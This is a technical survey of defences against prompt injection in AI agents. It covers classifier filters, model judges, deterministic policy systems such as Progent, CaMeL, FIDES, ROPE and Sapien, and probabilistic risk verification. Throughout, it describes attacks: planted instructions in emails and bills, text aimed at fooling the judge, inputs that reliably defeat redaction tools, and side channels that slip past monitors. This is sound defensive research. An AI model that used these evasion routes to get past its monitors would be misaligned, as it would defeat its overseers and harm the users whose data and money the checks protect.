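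With scores this far apart, moving the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 changes few verdicts. An attack that scores as low as an ordinary greeting will get through at any practical threshold. In the main PVDetector tests, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless requests but missed over 90% of attacks that falsely declared the earlier task finished.

One way to compare two filters fairly is to set both to the same false positive rate and count the attacks each catches. Meta reports that at a rate of 1%, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%. The area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, despite this large difference at the low false positive rates a working product needs. The test used jailbreaks, which are direct attempts to override a model's safety training, so the 97.5%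 may not apply to injections in documents.

A threshold chosen on one sample may also perform differently on another. Wang and colleagues set PVDetector's threshold to flag at most 1% of 100 harmless requests. On the remaining harmless requests in the main tests, the false positive rate ranged from 0.34% to 2.68%, depending on the model.

A prompted judge may have no numerical threshold, but changing its prompt can have a similar effect to moving one. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did not understand the term "prompt injection", so they added a definition. The model then caught far more injections but raised many more false alarms. GPT-4.1 did much better on both measures, which moving a threshold cannot achieve.

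| Model used by PromptArmor | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a definition | 0.06% | 60.24% |
| GPT-3.5 with a definition | 11.24% | 15.74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% |

Very small models may perform poorly whether or not they reason before answering. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.57% of clean tool results when it answered immediately and missed 75.71% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first.

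### When attacks are rare

Even a filter with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 texts, of which 10 contain attacks, and its filter detects 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. The filter would flag about 9 attacks and about 100 harmless texts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
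| Harmless texts | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of about 109 alarms, or 8%, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of texts that contain attacks, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pr*/(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is this small, reducing *f* raises that share much more than increasing *r* does. Perfect detection would add only one true alarm, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.09% would make half of the alarms real.

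Published test results can hide this problem. Protect AI reports that 91.59% of its filter's flags were correct in a test on 20,000 prompts. Given the accuracy and detection rate on the same model card, about half of those prompts must have been attacks, and the filter must have flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. If only 10 of 10,000 texts were attacks, the same error rates would produce about 930 false alarms, and only about 1% of flags would be correct.

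How much harm these mistakes do depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag stops a task, the filter in the worked example interrupts about 100 legitimate tasks to stop 9 attacks. If a person reviews the flags, they see about eleven false alarms for every real attack and may start approving flagged texts without reading them. A sanitiser may do less harm, because a document can still be useful after losing a sentence. The proportion of attacks can also change quickly, because attackers choose their targets. An agent that pays a company's invoices may face far more than one attack per thousand texts.

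### When the judge reads the attacker's text

A language model that judges untrusted text is itself vulnerable to injection. Its instructions and the attacker's words share one context, as they do in the agent, so an attacker can address the judge directly, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a payment. A small encoder filter cannot carry out an instruction because it only produces scores, but an attacker can still look for wording that scores low.

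A judge is usually less exposed than an agent. It answers one narrow question, and if it has no tools, an attacker who controls it can only make it return a wrong verdict. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, about 55% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent, but the same model missed only 0.13% of contaminated texts when it served as the guard. However, those attacks were designed to hijack the agent, not to persuade the guard.

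DataSentinel, a 2025 detector, uses this weakness. Its developers trained a model to be easy to hijack, and the detector prompts that model to repeat a secret code while processing the untrusted text. If the model fails to return the code, the text probably contains an injection. The method can mistake ordinary requests for attacks, since they are instructions too. In the main PVDetector tests, DataSentinel flagged 37% to 40% of harmless requests.

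A developer can also keep untrusted text away from the judge. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its programming agent, by withholding tool results from the classifier that checks the agent's actions. An attacker's text can then reach the classifier only indirectly, for example if the agent copies it into a tool call.

However, the withheld text may be the only evidence that an action is legitimate. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list, which arrives as a tool result and includes paying the electricity bill. Without the list, a judge cannot determine whether a payment is part of the task, so it must either block legitimate payments or allow ones that were never on the list.

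The survey by Wang and colleagues found that many defences seem effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress context, but fail on tasks where the agent needs that context to decide what to do. *Agent-Sentry* compromises by giving the judge short excerpts and records of where values came from. This preserves some of the evidence but still leaves the attacker a little room to address the judge.

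### Detecting lies and judging actions

OpenAI's engineers compared detecting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The comparison fits filters that examine only incoming text. An email announcing a supplier's new bank account can have the same wording whether the supplier or a thief wrote it, and the filter then cannot tell who did. Better training can help a filter catch clumsy attacks containing orders that no supplier would write, but a careful attacker can leave those orders out.

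A judge that evaluates actions may not need to detect the deception behind them. Jia and colleagues ask whether a step serves the user's task, rather than whether it looks harmful. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox, a bank transfer fails this test however convincing the email that prompted it, and the judge does not need to find that email or know that an attack took place. *AutoDojo* makes the same point about defences that limit actions, which "need not recognize the injection itself". These defences do need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

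This reply works best when the user's request is specific. A request to pay the bill that came this morning doesn't give the account number, so paying a forged bill would still seem to serve the task.

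## Rules that follow the task and the origin of data

Besides the text of an action, ordinary code can check whether the current task calls for a tool, whether an account number came from the user or from a stranger's email, and what the agent did earlier. Such a rule is still deterministic, but its result also depends on the user's request and the history of the run.

### Lists of permitted tools

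The simplest rule that depends on the task is an allowlist. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task needs, and code blocks calls to any others. An agent summarising an inbox then cannot send money, whatever instructions an email contains.

An allowlist fails when the attack uses the same tool as the task. Refunding a friend requires `send_money`, and once that tool is on the list, the agent can send any amount to anyone. An allowlist can also be too strict, because it must permit a tool completely or not at all. *Sapien* describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model writing the allowlist left out `send_email`, citing the risk of data theft, and the task failed because the to-do list required a reply.

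### Rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) extends the rules from tool names to arguments. A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions, for example, only if the recipient is a particular person. Code checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

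A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the call to `send_email` fails because no rule allows it.

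Updating the policy is risky because the model that proposes new rules has to read tool results, which may contain an attack. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If the new policy allows only calls that the current one already allows, it takes effect automatically. Any other update needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, which Shi, He and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

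With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent lowered the rate to 3.9%, compared with 70.3% for the undefended agent. In both tests, the researchers had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement offers no protection under that setting, so the figures reflect how well GPT-4o writes policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy was never updated, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

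*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when tool results contain an attack. The solver detects any such expansion but cannot determine whether it is legitimate. Adding the Slack tools after reading Alice's email and adding `send_email` after reading the stranger's are both expansions prompted by the text of an email, and the approver has to decide which is legitimate.

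### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

Progent compares arguments with permitted values but does not record where the arguments came from. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, records their origin and also keeps untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's design, which builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. It never reads untrusted text such as emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

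Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and message him about a meeting. The plan is to read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. An instruction planted in the channel cannot add another step, because the plan already exists. But the instruction could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address.

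CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would stop the message from going to the attacker. It would also stop the message if the address really were Bob's, because that address would come from the same untrusted channel.

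CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures and add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks in which the agent must read something before deciding what to do, because it has to make its plan first.

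### Labels that spread with the data

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. The system gives every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a text that draws on both.

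FIDES has two basic rules. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. The second rule limits what an attacker can steal even after an injection has taken control of the agent.

FIDES assumes that every word in a model's context influenced its output, because it is hard to trace which ones did. Once an untrusted email enters the context, every later decision counts as untrusted, and the first rule blocks most useful actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted content in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name. To summarise three emails and post the result on Slack, the planner has a quarantined model write the summary into a second variable, then passes that variable to the messaging tool without reading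 it. The decision to send the message remains trusted even though the text is untrusted, and the policy for that tool can allow this combination. An injection could still make the summary empty or misleading.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of untrusted text, such as when the user wants a calendar event created whenever an email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to change this one-bit answer, but cannot use it to pass a new instruction to the planner.

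Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| AgentDojo tasks | No policy | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the lost utility everywhere except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

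The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies. They had marked every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks. A company labelling its own data would have to guess where attacks might appear. The test policies also left out the check on whether arguments were trusted, so an account number copied from a forged bill could have passed.

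### Accepting different sources for different tasks

A fixed boundary between trusted and untrusted sources blocks many legitimate requests. If a user asks the agent to reply to the address in Lily's email, that email should be an acceptable source for the address, but not for unrelated payments. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the accepted sources depend on the request.

ROPE can accept a value from three places: the user's request and account identity, content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, and protected fields in the user's own records, such as past transactions. A model called the router reads the request, but never tool results, and decides which of these places may supply each sensitive argument. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, code checks that each value restricted in this way appears whole in an accepted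 text, so `evil.com` does not pass merely because a trusted text contains `notevil.com`.

*APEX* (2026), a paper on another defence, points out that labels can be lost or diluted as a model reworks the values they describe. ROPE avoids this problem by checking only the final value instead of following it through the model's reasoning. However, it refuses correct values that the agent has calculated or reworded.

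Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. The agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% undefended and none with CaMeL. Adapting the rules to the request made a large difference. The agent completed only 18.3% of tasks when every value had to come from the request itself, and 30.6% of attacks succeeded when any value the agent had come across was acceptable.

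The defence depends on a capable router. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened 2 default rules. Replacing it with Gemini-3-Flash, a weaker model that loosened 67, raised attack success to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule brought attack success to 0% with every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

In one task that ROPE fails, the user asks the agent to download an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill, which ROPE treats as text anyone could have written, so it refuses the payment. It would refuse a forged bill for the same reason. Across the tests without attacks, 96 failed tasks included a refusal by ROPE, and in 83 of them the agent needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written.

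### Policies over sequences of calls

Some requirements apply to a whole run. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team's agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A check on individual calls cannot enforce this, because the violation is a call that the agent never makes. Their system, CaMeLoT, examines CaMeL's plan before it runs. It converts the plan's code into a map of possible states, and a model checker searches the map exhaustively for a path that breaks the rule. If the checker finds one, the planner receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan.

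CaMeLoT needs a complete plan in advance, whereas Sapien, which Google researchers published in October 2026, works with agents that plan as they go. Sapien's policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls with regular expressions, a notation normally used for text patterns. A policy can require one call before another, allow a choice between calls or let a call repeat. It can also store the result of one call and check the arguments of later calls against it.

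Sapien's policy can handle a request such as "refund the person who sent me money last week". It requires the agent to call `list_transactions` first, then allows `send_money` only to a sender, and for an amount, found in last week's transactions. If an email tells the agent to pay an account that does not appear in those transactions, the code blocks the payment. A static rule can only allow or forbid `send_money` outright, and fixed conditions on its arguments do not help because the request contains neither a name nor an amount.

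The policy still has gaps. An attacker who sent the user a dollar last week also counts as a sender, though they can get back only that dollar if the policy ties each amount to the person who sent it. If several people sent money, the request does not make clear which of them the user meant, and the policy allows a payment to any of them.

A model writes these policies, so an attacker who could influence it could change the policy instead of having to get past it. That model therefore receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, and *Sapien* assumes that attackers can write neither. The refund check does use the transaction history, which may contain an attacker's text, but only as data for a test that is already fixed, so a note attached to a transaction cannot change the test. *Sapien* adds that translating one request into a policy is a narrower job than carrying out a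 long task, so the model has fewer chances to go wrong.

Writing a policy without seeing the data leads to wrong guesses. In one case the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed "London Luxury".

Sapien makes an exception when the user delegates the instructions themselves, as in "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". The first policy allows the agent to fetch that page but leaves the later steps unspecified. After the agent fetches the page, the model uses its contents to write the rest of the policy. The page is in effect part of the user's request, so anyone who can edit it can add tasks.

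Code cannot test every condition. If the user wants a summary of some notes emailed to Alice, code can restrict the recipient to her and require the agent to read the notes first, but it cannot tell whether the email is a faithful summary. A Sapien policy can ask a model judge that yes/no question, showing it the notes and the draft email but not the rest of the run. Text in the notes might fool the judge. But the judge can only block calls that the rest of the policy allows, so a fooled judge could let a bad summary go to Alice, but not to a stranger.

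### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

Most tests plant an injection and count how often the attack succeeds, so a good result may be largely due to the model's own resistance. Sapien's developers instead assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and could propose any tool call. They also assumed that every judge would answer yes, and that any part of a policy written from an attacker's text would allow everything. They then asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

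For AgentDojo, the researchers paired user tasks with attack goals to get 949 cases. An automated check first looked for attacks that needed a forbidden tool. Other checks replayed the benchmark's known attacks and had a model search for an attack that the policy would allow. The researchers settled the remaining cases by hand. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out.

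| Test | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools. It includes no attacks, so the researchers wrote their own and aimed them at the tools and data each task needs, which is why the allowlist did so badly. The range of 62.5–85.0% comes from only 40 attacks per model, so one attack changes a result by 2.5 percentage points. These figures cannot be compared with the attack success rates for Progent or ROPE, because in those tests the agent could ignore an injection.

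Of the AgentDojo attacks that remained possible, 82.1% depended on meaning, usually because the harm lay in the content of a permitted message or file, or in the agent's final reply. One attack goal, which only required the agent to output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of all the successes. Another 16.1% used read-only tools that the policy allowed, for example to visit a web page of the attacker's choice. In the last 1.8%, Sapien's language could have expressed a stricter policy than the one the model wrote. The analysis assumed that every judge was fooled, so working judges would stop some of the attacks in the largest group.

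With Sapien, the agent completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than it did without a policy, depending on the model. Tasks took much longer, however, averaging 66–144 seconds with Sapien and 12–62 seconds without. Writing the policy accounted for most of the added time, while the checks in code took less than a millisecond per step.

### What the guarantees cover

Each system guarantees something narrower than "the agent is safe", and each guarantee depends on conditions that the code cannot establish.

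| System | What the code guarantees | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The set of permitted calls does not grow without approval | For safety, a correct first policy and correct approvals |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the plan, and every call satisfies the policy on its values' tags | A trustworthy request, correct tags and correct policies |
| FIDES | Every call satisfies the label rules, and secret data does not flow directly to an unauthorised reader | Correct labels and correct policies |
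| ROPE | A value under an origin rule appears in an accepted source | Truthful sender identities, protected records and a complete list of sensitive arguments |
| Sapien | Every call fits a sequence that the policy permits | A policy that matches the request, and tools that work as documented |

All five also assume that every relevant tool call passes through the check, but in practice some calls can bypass it. For example, when Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its external tools, it does not check calls to tools built into the agent.

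Small errors in a policy can matter. One of Sapien's policies specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems trust the user's request even though the user may have pasted an attacker's text into it, and that FIDES as deployed treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. An agent might also save an attacker's account number in a trusted record and read it back later. ROPE's proof therefore requires that any value the agent writes to such a record pass a check at least as strict as the checks on its later uses.

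Even when every assumption holds, information can leak through side channels. If an agent visits a public website only when a secret document mentions a merger, the visit reveals the merger even though no secret text leaves the system. FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker can trigger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's error handling makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and recommends a language designed for security.

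A permitted action can also contain harmful text. Ma and colleagues classified all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests with fixed attacks. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, it was in content sent to a permitted destination. For example, a user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the article contained an instruction to send her a phishing link. Alice was the right recipient, so ROPE allowed the message. In the other 7, the user had let a sensitive value come entirely from text that the attacker could write. None of these cases violates ROPE's guarantee, because the guarantee covers only arguments with an origin rule.

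When a request is vague, so is the policy Sapien writes for it. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either, and one of them may be the attacker. Sapien's developers suggest that a future version could ask the user to clarify such a request before writing the policy.

### Measuring how often a person must be asked

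The usual comparison of completion rates may be unfair to these systems. Many agent products ask the user to approve consequential actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that benchmarks in effect give an undefended agent unlimited approvals, while a defended agent has to finish without any. They propose measuring how much an agent can safely do without asking, which they call autonomy.

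One measure is the total number of approvals the agent needs across the tasks it completes. The other, TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 counts only tasks that need none. An ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential call, while an agent with labels needs it only when a call fails the policy check.

Deterministic controls made an o3-mini agent more useful on AgentDojo, as measured by the share of tasks it completed without any approval. The ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, compared with 35.5% after adding labels and policy checks and 50.1% with FIDES. The total number of approvals, averaged over five runs, fell from 48.2 to 32.4 with labels and 18.8 with FIDES, while the overall completion rate stayed about the same.

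Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and policies and can therefore avoid steps that would need approval. It completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user for approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so a to-do list with ten consequential tasks requires one question instead of ten.

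Endorsement saves time but makes more depend on a single answer. A user who endorses a long email vouches for every line of it, including any planted instruction they missed, and the code then treats that instruction as trusted. The measures count this as one interruption and treat the user's answer as correct. Kolluri and colleagues expect fewer questions to reduce the fatigue that leads people to approve things without reading them, but they did not test this with real users.

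## Combining rules with uncertain judgments

A system such as FIDES can apply its rules exactly if every piece of data is labelled correctly, but somebody has to supply the labels. A company with a million files will probably use a classifier to find the sensitive ones, and a classifier returns a score such as 0.45 rather than a yes or no. *Sapien* handles uncertain conditions by asking a model judge a yes/no question, so the rule receives an answer with no measure of uncertainty. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the score and carries it through the rules. Code then decides whether to allow a tool call by comparing the total risk with a single threshold.

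### Two scores below the threshold

In their first example, a policy forbids an agent to send text to an outside service if the text depends on a message containing sensitive company information. The user has sent one message with unreleased revenue figures for a codenamed project and another asking for a press release based on those figures. A classifier puts the risk at 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. An ordinary rule needs a true or false answer, so the developer sets a cut-off of 0.5 for each message. Both scores are below the cut-off, so the rule lets the agent send the text.

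The policy, however, depends on whether at least one message is sensitive. If the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75), or about 0.59. If the messages are never both sensitive, the risks add up to 0.70. The chance could be as low as 0.45 if the second message is sensitive only when the first one is.

If two events have probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one happens is between max(*a*, *b*) and min(1, *a* + *b*). The chance that both happen is between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). The two scores alone do not determine where in these ranges the true probabilities lie. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the highest probability the scores allow, here 0.70, and block the call because it exceeds 0.5. This is cautious, because they would also block the call if the true probability were 0.45.

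### Two filters that miss the same attacks

A second defence adds less protection when it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. Suppose two input filters each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack must get past both to succeed. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get through, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second filter adds no protection. Filters with similar training data or the same underlying model are likely to miss many of the same attacks, so multiplying their error rates would greatly overstate the protection.

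Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an extreme example, in which an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. If the tool fails on 10% of files, multiplying the two failure rates would give a joint failure rate of 1%. But if the tool missed a phone number the first time, it will miss it again, so the joint rate is still 10%.

A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter flags 2% of harmless texts, the pair will flag between 2% and 4%. A developer could therefore get more interruptions and little added security. Developers can check how much security the second filter adds by running both filters on the same attacks and counting how many get past both.

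### Carrying risk through a run

Solko-Breslin and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a programming language of facts and if-then rules. Each starting fact, such as "this file is sensitive", has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. Each tool call adds rules for how sensitivity spreads. A copy is sensitive if the original is, and a merged file is sensitive if either source is. A redacted file is sensitive only if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed.

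In their main example, an employee asks an agent to redact `a.txt`, combine it with `b.txt` and send the result to an outside company. The classifier gives `a.txt` a 0.9 chance of being sensitive and `b.txt` a 0.2 chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, so the redacted file has a 0.1 chance of being sensitive and the combined file has a 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 chance. If the three events were independent, the risk would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the redacted file and 0.272 for the combined file. A company that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation and allow it under the independence assumption.

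The gap between the risk under independence and the worst case is small here, but it can be enormous when harm requires several failures at once. If a leak requires ten checks to fail, and each fails 10% of the time, the risk is one in ten billion if the checks fail independently and 10% if they always fail together, which is the worst case.

### Computing the worst case

Longer runs are harder to work out by hand because the same file can affect the result in several ways. The exact method is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The program lists every combination of true and false facts and assigns a probability to each. The probabilities must add up to 1, combinations that break the rules get 0, and the probability of each starting fact must stay within its limits. The solver finds the assignment that gives the highest total probability to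 the combinations that violate the policy.

With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ combinations. The six facts in the file-sharing example give 64 combinations, but 30 facts would give more than a billion, too many to check before each tool call.

The faster method, a semidefinite program, tracks only the probability of each fact and the probability that both facts in each pair are true, or 465 numbers for 30 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules because any Datalog rule can be split into steps with at most two inputs. For example, the chance that at least one of two files is sensitive is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both are.

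The program arranges these numbers in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that the numbers from any real probability distribution satisfy. Some matrices that meet all the program's conditions don't correspond to a real distribution, so the solver searches a larger set than the exact method. The maximum it finds is therefore at least as high as the true worst case. The shortcut can cause unnecessary blocks, but it cannot make a run look safer than the exact calculation would.

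An engineer who knows how the errors are related can add that information. If one file being sensitive makes another more likely to be sensitive, for instance because they come from the same folder, the chance that at least one is sensitive is no higher than if the two were independent. In the press-release example, this would lower the worst case from 0.70 to 0.59.

### How the method performed

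Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 recorded agent runs from InterCode-NL2Bash, a command-line benchmark, and 377 from ATBench, a collection of runs for safety testing. They generated the classifier limits and redaction failure rates at random. A run counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, so the test measured how well faster methods reproduce the exact calculation. It did not involve real classifiers or live attacks. The researchers excluded runs with more than 12 starting facts and rules in total because the exact calculation was too slow on those runs.

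The table shows the share of unsafe InterCode runs that each method blocked. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) introduced Praline, an earlier system that also accounts for correlated errors.

| Method | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random sampling, assuming independence | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
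| Separate cut-off for each score | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |

On InterCode, all the runs that the semidefinite program blocked were unsafe by the exact calculation, compared with 97–98% of those that Praline blocked. The semidefinite program was also faster, averaging 0.2 seconds per run against Praline's 1.0 on InterCode, and 0.3 against 7.2 on ATBench. Praline was faster on a third set of tasks, on leaks in cryptographic software, taking 0.3 seconds against 1.9.

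The sampling results exaggerate the harm of assuming independence. The sampling method drew each probability from between its limits, while the exact calculation could use the upper limit. With upper limits, sampling blocked 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% of the unsafe runs at the three thresholds, so most of the original gap at two of them came from the choice of probabilities.

Assuming independence can also make a policy too strict. When all the input files were positively correlated and the threshold was 0.2, only 60.6% of the runs that sampling blocked were unsafe. The figure was 98.2% for the semidefinite program, which could use the correlation information.

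Long runs are a problem for any worst-case method. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, while it would be 63% if the risks were independent. The agent could not then share the result without asking a person, however harmless the files were. The method also needs a rule for the effect of every tool. The researchers had to write some of these rules by hand even for simple shell commands, and they acknowledge that nobody can write them in advance for scripts that an agent creates as it works.

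### How high an error rate could be

The calculation needs a figure for how often a tool fails. An engineer can test the tool on *N* examples with known answers and count the failures, *k*, but the observed rate *k*/*N* may be low by luck. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is exact in the sense that it comes directly from the binomial distribution. The bound is the failure rate *u* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures in *N* trials would be only α:

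Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*N*, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = α

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials from *N*. If the tool never failed, only the first term remains, so (1 − *u*)ᴺ = α and

*u* = 1 − α^(1/*N*)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 100 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3.0%. One failure in 100 raises the bound to 4.7%. Establishing a rate below 1% takes at least 299 trials without a failure, and establishing a rate below 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

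A policy that relies on 20 tools needs 20 such bounds, and each has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low could be much higher than 5%. One remedy is to divide α by 20, which roughly doubles the bound for any tool with no observed failures, for example from 0.3% to 0.6% after 1,000 trials.

These bounds assume that the test examples are independent and resemble the inputs the tool will receive. That may be reasonable for ordinary documents, but it is a much stronger assumption when an attacker can choose the inputs.

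### When an attacker can cause the failures

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker can influence what the agent reads and knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates. However, they also assume that the attacker's actions do not affect when the tools fail. They suggest that this could hold if a classifier receives inputs only from trusted sources, or if it is robust to the changes an attacker can make. They do not test whether either condition holds in practice.

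An attacker who finds a format that the redaction tool always misses can use it every time. The tool then fails on all of this attacker's files, even if it fails on only 10% of ordinary ones. In the file-sharing example, this raises the redacted file's risk from at most 0.1 to 0.9, and the worst case for the combined file from 0.3 to 1. The monitor would still calculate 0.3 and could allow the transfer.

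The worst-case calculation does not solve this problem, because it allows for every possible correlation between failures but keeps each tool's own failure rate within its stated limits. The attack pushes the rate outside those limits. The attacker may not need to write the file, because a hijacked agent could search a company's existing documents for ones that the tool handles badly.

The assumption is most plausible when a classifier labels a company's own files, which outsiders cannot write to, before the agent starts work. The rules then carry each label through the run, so a hijacked agent cannot lower a file's risk by encoding or rewording a copy, provided the policy correctly describes the agent's tools.

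An input filter for incoming email has to read text from strangers, so it cannot be isolated in this way and must be robust instead. Training it to withstand particular changes to the wording does not guarantee that it will withstand others. Withholding tool results from an action judge, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, isolates the judge only partially.

A developer can check how much a policy depends on the assumption by setting the failure rate of every tool an attacker can influence to 1. If the total risk is still below the threshold, the policy doesn't rely on those tools resisting attack. In the file-sharing example the total reaches 1, so all the protection depends on the redaction tool.

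### Which control should have the last word

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that code must make the final decision. In their design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, a deterministic policy allows or denies it, and separate code carries it out. They claim only that this prevents forbidden actions, so an agent allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

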